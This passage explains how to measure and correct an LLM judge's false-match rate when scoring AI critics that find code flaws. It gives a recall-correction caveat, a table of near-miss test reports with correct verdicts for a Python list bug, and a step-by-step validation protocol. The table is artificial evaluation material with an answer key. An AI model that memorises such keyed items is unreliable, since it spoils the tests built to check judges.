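The formula can give a negative estimate of recall, for example when the false-match rate is 5% and a critic's observed recall is 3%. This can happen by chance, or because the measured false-match rate is too high for that critic. The evaluator should then report that recall is too low to distinguish from zero. If the judge accepts false matches almost as often as true ones, the formula's denominator is close to zero, so a small change in observed recall produces a large change in the estimate.

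The correction also applies only to averages. It can estimate that the true number of hits in 100 is about 5, not 9, but it can't identify which 5. An evaluator who wants to know what kinds of flaws a critic misses, or who uses each verdict to train a critic, has to improve the judge.

### Testing a judge with near misses

A better validation study would include reports that are deliberately close to the reference flaw. The table shows such a set for the Python bug, under the rule that a report must give the same cause to match but can cite any line.

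| Test report | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "The outer list holds *n* references to one object." | Match | The judge depends on shared wording |
| C: "This append changes every row, because the rows are all the same list." | Match | It insists on the recorded line |
| B: "This multiplication raises an error when `n` is negative." | No match | It compares only the line |
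| "Every call to `make_rows` returns the same list." | No match | It compares only the type of defect |
| "This multiplication raises an error when `n` is 2.5." | No match | It credits any real flaw |
| D: the corrected line, without explanation | No match | It supplies a reason that the critic didn't give |
| E: "This function may have a problem with lists." | No match | It accepts vague reports |

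The evaluator can produce many such reports by changing one part of a correct explanation, for example the variable, the mechanism or the condition that triggers the bug. A language model can write the drafts, but a person should check them, because an altered explanation is sometimes true.

1. Write the matching criterion, including the verdicts for half-right reports, before looking at any of the judge's results.
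2. Adjust the prompt on one set of works and measure the judge on another, as Xi and colleagues did.
3. Draw a random sample of real pairs from every critic, including pairs that the judge rejected. Checking only the accepted ones reveals false matches but not missed ones.
4. Add the near misses, and mix them with the real pairs so that the raters can't tell which is which.
5. Have at least two people rate every pair independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the critic's name.
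6. Report sensitivity and the false-match rate for the random sample, and a separate false-match rate for each kind of near miss.

The near-miss results shouldn't be used directly in the correction formula, because near misses are much more common in the test than in real critiques. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of near misses and 0.5% of unrelated reports. If near misses make up 5% of the real non-matches, the overall false-match rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 2.5%. For a critic that often gives wrong reasons, near misses might make up 30% of non-matches, and the rate would be over 12%.

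The random sample needs to include roughly 750 true non-matches to measure a false-match rate of about 2% to within one percentage point. Most of these are obvious, so raters can check them quickly and spend most of their time on the near misses.

The disputed pairs should stay in the results. The evaluator can calculate the judge's error rates twice, once counting every disputed pair as a match and once counting none. If the choice changes which critic ranks first, people should decide the disputed pairs for those critics. A new judge model, a new prompt or a critic with a different writing style can change the error rates, so the evaluator needs to repeat at least part of the check each time.
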